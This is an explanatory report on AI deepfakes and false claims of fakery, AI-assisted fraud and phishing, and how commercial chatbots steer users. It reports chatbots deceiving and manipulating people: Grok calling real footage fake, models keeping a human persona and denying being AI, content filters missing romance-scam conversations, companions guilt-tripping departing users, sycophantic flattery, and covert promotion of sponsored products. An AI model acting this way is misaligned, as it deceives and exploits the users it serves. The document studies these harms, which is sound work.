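In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had attended, and news organisations had filmed them.

A year later, when reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, he said it was probably AI. According to Good Morning America, an official had already implied that the video was real and showed a contractor doing maintenance. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media, saw no evidence that it was AI-generated. Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", as AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* reports. The same day, Venezuela's communications minister questioned whether a video of an American strike was genuine.

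People sometimes have to prove that genuine videos of themselves are real. During the Iran war in March 2026, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. When he gave a televised press briefing, social media users claimed that a frame showed six fingers on one hand, a familiar flaw in AI images, though he had five. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, then contradicted fact-checkers by telling users the footage was AI-generated.

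Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how PolitiFact checked it. The beams and shelves matched earlier footage of the café, which had also posted pictures of the visit. Farid's company found no sign of AI in the sound or images. A second team's analysis of Netanyahu's videos gave mixed results, but it found that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as doubters had claimed. Some people still weren't convinced, arguing that the coffee should have spilled and that a ring disappeared in another video.

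More footage from Netanyahu's own account could do little to persuade people who already thought the account was posting fakes. The café's pictures were better evidence because they came from someone else. The episode does not show how many people were fooled. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days, but that count includes posts that joked about the claim or denied it.

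Blaming AI is not always dishonest. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but such a sweeping accusation cannot be checked, and it also casts doubt on genuine footage of the riots.

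People may also reject a fake for reasons that would lead them to reject a genuine recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a deepfake audio recording from Sudan's civil war, which an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024. In it, the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most people distrusted the recording, but mainly because it conflicted with their politics. Distrust of the source accounted for 37% of the reasons in the study's analysis, and support for al-Burhan for 15%. They would probably have distrusted the recording even if it had been real.

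### Exposure to deepfakes and warnings about them

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, 2020), an early experiment in Britain, found that a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them. Those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media. The study predates today's video generators, which make far more convincing fakes.

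Deepfakes can damage politicians' reputations even when viewers realise they are fake, according to an experiment described by PsyPost, a psychology news site. American participants who watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi thought less of her, but they did not become more sympathetic to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

Warnings can themselves make people distrust what is true. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. This did not help them spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think any video was fake, including genuine ones. Grohmann and colleagues cite two other studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which awareness of misinformation reduced the credibility of accurate information.

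A general warning about deepfakes can cause more mistakes than it prevents, because most of what people see is genuine. As an invented example, suppose someone watches 1,000 political videos, 50 of them fake, and normally believes them all. If a warning makes the person reject a tenth of the videos at random, it prevents 5 false beliefs and creates 95 false doubts. A false belief can be more harmful than a false doubt, but probably not 19 times more harmful in an ordinary case. Warnings need to help people distinguish real videos from fake ones, which a reminder that deepfakes exist does not do. Provenance data might help, though Ashraf cites evidence that incomplete or falsified data can increase distrust of authentic content.

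In experiments, false claims of fakery have had little effect on trust in the media as a whole. Schiff and colleagues found no clear difference in media trust between people who read a claim that a scandal was fake and people who saw no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms what journalists reported. Grohmann and colleagues found no clear difference even in that comparison. People who thought the genuine video was a deepfake did trust the media less, but the distrust may have come first. These experiments can't rule out that years of such claims reduce trust.

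### What surveys of trust can show

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys people in dozens of countries about the news each year. In its 2026 report, 37% of respondents trusted the news generally and a fifth trusted answers from AI chatbots, according to Press Gazette. In the UK, 6% trusted the chatbots' answers.

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news. That is more than double the figure for the whole population, presumably because people who trust chatbots are more likely to use them. Only 4% of users regularly clicked through to the original sources, so most rarely see who is vouching for a claim.

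Trust in news has fallen, but the timing does not clearly point to AI as the cause. Earlier editions of the report put trust at 44% in 2021 and 40% in 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. It stayed at 40% until 2025, while AI-made images and video became much more realistic and common. The latest drop to 37% could be a delayed effect of AI, but wars, elections and politicians' attacks on journalists could equally have contributed.

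Even a closer match in timing would not show that deepfakes caused the fall in trust. AI might reduce trust in other ways, for instance if readers dislike newspapers that use it to write articles. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar groups of people who differed in their exposure to AI fakes. A fall in trust is also not harmful if people have stopped believing unreliable outlets.

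### Is the alarm worse than the fakes?

Sceptics argue that misinformation is a small part of what most people read and watch. Schiff and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2021 that found this for fake news. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier add that AI mainly increases the supply of misinformation, while its spread is limited by demand. The internet already held far more false stories than anyone would read, and people who wanted them could easily find them.

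Evidence from Canada's 2025 election partly supports the sceptics. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most deepfakes reached small audiences and came from accounts with little visibility. But highly realistic fabricated images were rare and still received more engagement than most other political categories. One believable fake at a tense moment could matter more than thousands of obvious ones, and measuring the average share of fakes in what people read would not reveal this.

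The fact that few people see deepfakes is also a much stronger argument against the claim that fakes deceive people than against the claim that they make people doubt real evidence. Someone who has never seen a deepfake can still dismiss a genuine video because they know deepfakes exist. In a 2019 survey cited by Schiff and colleagues, which predates the current generation of AI tools, 89% of Americans said they encountered made-up news at least sometimes.

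If doubt depends on how common people think fakes are, journalists and researchers who exaggerate the threat may add to that doubt. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* showed a random group of its readers how hard it was to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself also fell.

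Yet these readers visited the newspaper's website and app 2.5% more often in the days that followed, and slightly more of them were still subscribers five months later. The researchers think a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even to readers who have grown warier of all news. People who have no news source they consider reliable may respond differently, but the experiment could not include them because it studied the newspaper's own readers.

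## How much does AI add to fraud?

AI makes fraud cheaper, mainly by doing the writing, translation and conversation that criminals would otherwise do themselves or force others to do. It can also imitate the voice or face of someone the victim trusts. Nobody has measured how much more money criminals take as a result. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but some of those losses would have happened without AI, and other victims may never have learned that a scammer used it.

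### What a scam costs to run

A fraudster has to find a target, win that person's trust and take the money. Most targets drop out before paying, so the money from the few who do has to cover the cost of contacting everyone else.

Suppose one person in 1,000 falls for a scam and loses $2,000. The scam brings in an average of $2 for each person contacted. If a caller earning $12 an hour spends ten minutes on each person, the wages come to $2 per person and the scam breaks even. If software does the same work for three cents per person, almost all of the $2 is profit, and the scam would still make money even if only one person in 50,000 paid. At that price, fraudsters can give almost anyone the personal attention they once reserved for a few promising targets.

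AI helps criminals less with taking the money, because they still have to move it through bank or cryptocurrency accounts before anyone freezes it. A group gains little from reaching more victims if it is already laundering as much money as it can.

### The main kinds of AI-assisted fraud

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months and then introduces a fake investment. The victim sees invented profits, pays in more and often discovers the fraud only when trying to withdraw the money. Language models can write the messages, and face-swapping software can disguise the scammer during an occasional video call.

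In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble who needs money at once. Criminals ran this scam long before AI, but a voice clone lets them sound like the actual relative. Other fraudsters use deepfakes of celebrities or well-known business leaders to advertise fake investments.

Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate company executives. In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after joining a video conference with what looked like several familiar colleagues, including the chief financial officer. The colleagues were pre-recorded deepfakes. Ashraf argues that the situation mattered as well as the faces, because the transaction was supposedly confidential, the other people on the call seemed to accept it, and interrupting to check their identities would have looked unprofessional.

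Investment scams account for larger reported losses than the cases that attract the most attention. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In complaints that mentioned AI, investment scams accounted for $632 million in losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, accounted for $30 million, only slightly more than the single theft in Hong Kong. Romance and other confidence scams accounted for $19 million. The report puts losses from family-emergency scams at just over $5 million.

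### Inside the scam compounds

Organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of the romance-baiting business. They traffic many of their workers, hold them in compounds and punish those who miss their quotas. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

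In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust, mostly through scripted text conversations. The remaining 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. The percentages come from this one operation, but insiders elsewhere also described junior workers gaining victims' trust and then handing them to senior staff.

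From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies that took account of the earlier conversation. Some groups were also testing whether one worker could use AI to talk to several victims at once.

None of the insiders described a group that had automated the whole process. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. In August 2026, Eric Huber, an investigator at TD Bank, said the tools he had examined "help some poor person do the scamming" and did not automate it (SmarterArticles, *The AI Fraud Factory*, 2026).

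Gressel and colleagues expect AI to eventually handle all the conversations, because models are getting cheaper and police cannot raid software as they can a compound. But the senior staff could then limit the operation's income. In an operation of 300 people, about 260 hold conversations. If AI let each of them handle twice as many, the operation could keep its present workload with 130 of them, or pass twice as many victims to the senior staff. Its income would double only if the senior staff could also take and launder twice as much money.

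### A week with an AI friend

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust as well as a person by asking volunteers to chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online and that both strangers were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human and the AI both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversations platonic.

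On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners 18%. In questionnaires afterwards, participants also reported trusting the AI more. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". Unlike a person, the AI couldn't be distracted by other work or lose interest, which may explain much of its advantage.

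Only 22 people completed the study, so the percentages represent about ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's. Because everyone received both requests, the strength of this result depends on how many people agreed to both. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18% of the time if nobody agreed to both. The difference in overall trust is stronger evidence, because chance would produce one that large only 0.7% of the time.

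The two requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did not have a real scammer's months of practice or face the same pressure to succeed. The study therefore does not show that AI is better than professional scammers at getting people to follow a request.

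Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Participants had agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment could not show how many would have answered a stranger's message. Real scammers, however, have months to work with. They also drop people who seem sceptical or poor, so even a modest ability to build trust could be valuable to them.

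### Why the safeguards missed it

The researchers next tested whether three leading models would disclose that they were AI. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the same instructions to maintain a human persona and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None disclosed it in any of the 300 attempts. Some participants in the seven-day study had also become suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted the AI's explanations.

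Content filters did no better. The team could not ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies, so it used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the filters identified a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two flagged 2% or less, but all of these were false alarms. In one case, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

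Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contained threats and demands for money. Romance-baiting conversations contain neither until late in the fraud, when a human may have taken over. The earlier messages each look like ordinary kindness, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little to flag. Gressel and colleagues recommend examining whole conversations for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. A scammer could still avoid detection by moving the last part of the conversation to another service.

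### AI-written phishing emails

Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away passwords. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, and researchers have tested how well AI can do this.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of scam email on 101 people, divided into four groups. Of those who received ordinary scam emails, 12% clicked on the link, compared with 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person helped the AI. With about 25 people in each group, these rates could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low, so the results don't establish that AI and human experts were equally good.

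A much larger trial found lower rates and a clear human advantage. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,741 university employees as part of the university's security training. The researchers' software searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message.

| Type of email | Emails delivered | Share of recipients who clicked |
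|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

AI did not make generic phishing more effective. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of roughly 9,000 university employees, likewise found that AI-written emails generally worked about as well as human-written ones. The benefit came from personalisation, and the table may exaggerate it. The software could personalise emails only for people it could find information about, and those people were also more likely to click on generic emails. Among the people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on personalised emails, barely more than the 5.3% to 5.6% who clicked on generic ones. The models tended to turn long profiles into vague messages.

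Cost is the stronger reason for concern. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, which would cost $240 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, or $10 for each of the 24 clicks. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. A criminal could make far more money with AI despite its lower success rate. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

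Two features of the large trial may have kept its click rates down. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, notes that the employees had received security training and that the researchers used only simple models on their own computers. But the researchers also arranged for the university's spam filter to let the emails through. In a separate check, the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails.

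AI may be better than such filters at detecting phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of 381 emails correctly and did not flag any legitimate email as phishing. None of these experiments measured money lost, and many people who click a link stop before entering a password.

### What the FBI's figures measure

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The average loss was about $40,000 for complaints that mentioned AI, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints.

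The FBI applies the label "AI related" to any complaint that refers to AI, so the 4.3% is not an estimate of the losses that AI caused. The label could cover someone who lost money in a fake company that claimed to trade shares with AI, even if the scammers used none. It would also miss a victim of romance-baiting who never found out that their "girlfriend" wrote every message with ChatGPT.

Investment scams are expensive with or without AI, and they were much more common among the complaints that mentioned AI. The higher average loss in those complaints therefore does not show that AI made scams more damaging, either.

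| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Everything except investment | $13,100 | $14,500 to $18,200 |

The last row gives a range because the FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. Without investment scams, most of the difference in average losses disappears. In romance and technical support scams, people who mentioned AI lost less than average.

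The remaining differences could have other causes. Criminals may save their best deepfakes for the richest targets. People who lose large sums may also investigate more thoroughly and write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

### How much of the loss did AI cause?

The amount AI added to fraud is the difference between what criminals took and what they would have taken without it. Based on the interviews with insiders, AI could conceivably have played some part in all of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. In that case, it added about $660 million if it increased the criminals' takings by a tenth, or $3.6 billion if it doubled them. The share of scams that use AI is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

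The FBI notes that investment losses in complaints mentioning AI were far below the total for investment scams, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because it would also appear if most investment scammers used no AI.

Many victims also never report their losses, for example because they feel ashamed, so total losses are larger than the FBI's figure. AI's share of the total could be higher or lower than its share of reported losses, depending on whether victims of AI scams are less or more likely than others to complain.

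Reported losses do not clearly show an effect from chatbots. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. The last two increases were the largest in dollars, however, at more than $4 billion each. Cryptocurrency, greater willingness to report and changes in policing also affect these totals, and the FBI has no AI figures from before 2025 for comparison.

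In Australia, reported scam losses fell from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, according to the government's National Anti-Scam Centre. AI tools improved over the same period, so any extra losses they caused must have been smaller than the reductions from other causes. The totals themselves are hard to compare between countries because each country counts different things.

Some claims about AI fraud use the total for all internet crime. *FBI Cyber Crime Center Reports AI Deepfakes And Bots Stole $21 Billion* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) attributes the FBI's entire 2025 total to AI. That total is more than 23 times the losses in complaints that mention AI at all. The same mistake can appear in forecasts. If reported losses from all internet crime kept growing at 26% a year, they would reach $33 billion in 2027. A company selling fraud protection could present that as a forecast of AI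 fraud, although the calculation uses no data on AI.

### Are older people easier to fool?

Americans aged 60 and over reported the largest losses, at $7.7 billion in 2025, more than a third of the total. They also accounted for 39% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, although they filed only 14% of those complaints. The FBI's figures fit another explanation at least as well as the idea that age makes people gullible.

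| Age | Complaints | Average loss | Average loss to cryptocurrency investment scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $5,000 | $25,400 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $11,100 | $48,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $17,700 | $86,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $29,600 | $140,300 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $38,500 | $202,000 |

The average loss rises steadily with age from the twenties onwards, much as savings do. A scammer who empties the accounts of a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old will usually take far more from the older person, even if both are equally easy to deceive. People aged 60 and over filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of the American population.

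The age of the people who complain also varies with the kind of scam. Older people filed 45% of complaints about technical support scams, in which a criminal offers to fix a computer problem that usually does not exist. But people in their twenties filed more than three times as many complaints about sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) as people aged 60 and over.

Complaints don't measure how easily each age group is fooled, because nobody knows how many people in each group criminals approached. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting groups look for targets who have money and seem lonely or trusting. If older people are more likely to have savings, scammers will pursue them more often, and more of them will become victims even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

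An experiment can control who receives the message. In a test by Heiding and the news agency Reuters, described by Carrier Management (2025), about 11% of 108 older American volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing emails. The rate for personalised emails among working-age recipients in the university trial was similar, at 10%. The emails and participants differed too much between the two studies for a proper comparison, but the results show no sign of a large difference between the generations. A better test would be to send the same emails to people of different ages with similar experience of computers.

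The size of a loss is also an incomplete measure of the harm. A young worker who loses $5,000 may be unable to pay the rent, and a retired person who loses $200,000 may have no working years left to earn it back. Victims of romance-baiting also lose someone they believed was a friend or partner. The FBI's loss figures don't include the harm to the trafficked workers who write many of the messages. Cheaper AI could reduce demand for their labour, but as long as they cost less than the software, criminals have a reason to keep them and use AI to get more work out of each one.

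## How do commercial chatbots steer their own users?

Companies that run ordinary chatbots can profit from influencing their own users. In one experiment, a chatbot led most shoppers to choose a sponsored book, and in another, a companion chatbot kept people talking after they had said goodbye. Research on flattery is less consistent. Flattering advice made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel, but across 30 other kinds of decision it brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

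### An adviser with other interests

Lawyers and some financial advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first and disclose any conflicts of interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a chatbot owes its user no such duty and could favour an advertiser without the user knowing.

A company may earn money from a chatbot through subscriptions, advertising or users' data, and all three tend to grow when people use it more. Someone who asks about a persistent cough may need only two sentences telling them to see a doctor, but a long conversation would give the company more chances to show advertisements and learn about the user.

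Competition limits this conflict, because people can abandon a chatbot that gives bad advice, but only if they recognise the advice as bad. A user will notice that a recipe failed, but probably not that a different pair of headphones would have suited them better.

A chatbot may steer users because the company instructed it to or because its training led it to. A user who sees only the replies usually cannot tell which.

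### Dark patterns in conversation

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) identified 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots. They wrote their report, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation. They started from published lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and worked out what form each might take. They then collected examples from existing products and media reports, and tested some chatbots themselves. The table gives one example from each of their five groups of patterns.

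| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret with the words "Cross my heart", although company staff may read chats |
| Misleading information | Replika, a companion app, advertised "a companion that truly cares" |
| Prolonging use | ChatGPT ended a reply with a teaser about something it could reveal next |
| False emotional connection | A companion in the app Cute AI pleaded with a user not to "leave cruelly" |
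| Pressure to spend | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies", then suggested upgrading when the user tried to view one |

The catalogue describes what chatbots can do but not how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were already using some of the patterns, such as charging users to keep a companion's memories. Other examples are debatable. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude requested the dimensions of the room. Joshi and colleagues classify this as prompting people to share more than they intended, but the dimensions also help a chatbot recommend furniture that fits.

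Some of the examples also reflect a deliberate choice more clearly than others. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session. It shows "Keep chatting" as a large black button and the option to leave, "This was helpful", as small, plain text. Someone at OpenAI must have approved that layout. Meta AI's promise of secrecy could easily have come from a model imitating how friends talk. Even so, Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between products show the influence of design, because developers choose the training, instructions and safeguards.

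Manipulation by a chatbot is harder to detect than a manipulative button on a website. The button usually looks the same to many visitors, so a journalist can photograph it and a regulator can ask the company to change it, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time. A follow-up question may be helpful in one conversation, and it might take a comparison of thousands of conversations to reveal that the chatbot asks one whenever people are about to leave. Usually only the company has complete records of these conversations.

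Omissions are also harder to notice in conversation. A cookie banner normally shows some way to refuse, however small, but when a chatbot leaves out a cheaper product, the user sees no sign of it. People can also close a banner without feeling rude, which may be harder with a chatbot. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call designs that exploit the social side of such exchanges "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

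### Companions that make it hard to leave

A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which talking to such a chatbot reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Joshi and colleagues cite similar findings, but also a study that linked extensive use to greater loneliness and dependence.

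De Freitas and colleagues examined how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. The companions' replies came from the apps, but GPT-4o wrote the goodbyes that the paper's abstract calls "real farewells".

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

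These percentages apply to farewells, not to all conversations. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of real conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the other five apps said goodbye at these rates, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell. The share would be higher among heavy users, who said goodbye more often.

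The audit does not show whether the companies intended this behaviour. Character.ai, for example, offers millions of user-created characters, and some may be possessive because their creators wanted them to be. A model trained on romantic fiction might also produce clingy farewells without anyone intending it. But the companies can test for such replies as the researchers did, and they profit if users keep chatting.

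To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, though the neutral message was different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

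| Companion's reply | Average extra time | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
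| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, or an extra minute and 22 seconds.

Farewells that aroused curiosity kept people longest and caused no measurable backlash. Threatening or needy farewells also prolonged the conversation, but people disliked them much more. A company that tested several farewells and kept the most profitable one would therefore probably choose the one users were least likely to resent.

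Some people stayed out of curiosity, while others were angry and wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. In the experiment, people had only just met the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have been in any hurry to leave. The study also did not track whether they used companions more in the following weeks.

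### Why chatbots learn to flatter

A chatbot trained on people's ratings can become very sycophantic even if the raters only slightly prefer agreement and nobody wants a chatbot that flatters. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 55 times out of 100. A chatbot trained to give whichever answer they are more likely to choose may then agree almost every time, because agreement always has a slight advantage.

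A ChatGPT update showed this problem on a large scale. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update aimed to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It had also gone ahead with the release despite expert testers' reservations. In its first account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply before they have acted on it.

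### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

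In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked with a sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" than those given a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken its effect.

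No group considered its conflict without AI, so the non-sycophantic chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. The study compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that presented several perspectives, and found no increase after one conversation in how much people blamed the other person in a conflict.

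The same team looked for slower effects in a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants, who discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day, apart from one group that used no AI. By the end, those with the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact slightly lower than those with the neutral version did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people.

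Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the fear that flattery distorts decisions, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with a chatbot or decided alone.

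The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI advice to drive people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than deciding alone did.

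Two people may have good reasons to invest differently, so converging is not necessarily an improvement. But in tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, and it seems to have supplied useful information along with the flattery. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, perhaps because they had learned to give its praise less weight.

That may explain why the results differed for quarrels. A chatbot can give an investor new information about risk, but its only information about an argument between sisters is what one of them has typed. It has few facts to set against her account, so agreement makes up more of what it can offer. The studies also made different comparisons, because Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann could compare AI with no AI.

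People may like some flattery from chatbots without wanting ever more of it, which would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one to the neutral and challenging versions, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already flattered them. If people do want only some flattery, competition would not steadily increase flattery or eliminate it.

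### Chatbots that sell

Flattery usually benefits a company indirectly, but instructing a chatbot to promote a product can bring in money at once. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored e-book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% when an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top. If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book.

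Only 22.3% of those who talked with the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. This fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was told to hide its purpose. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a reduction that could be due to chance. The label did not show that the chatbot had also been talking down the other books.

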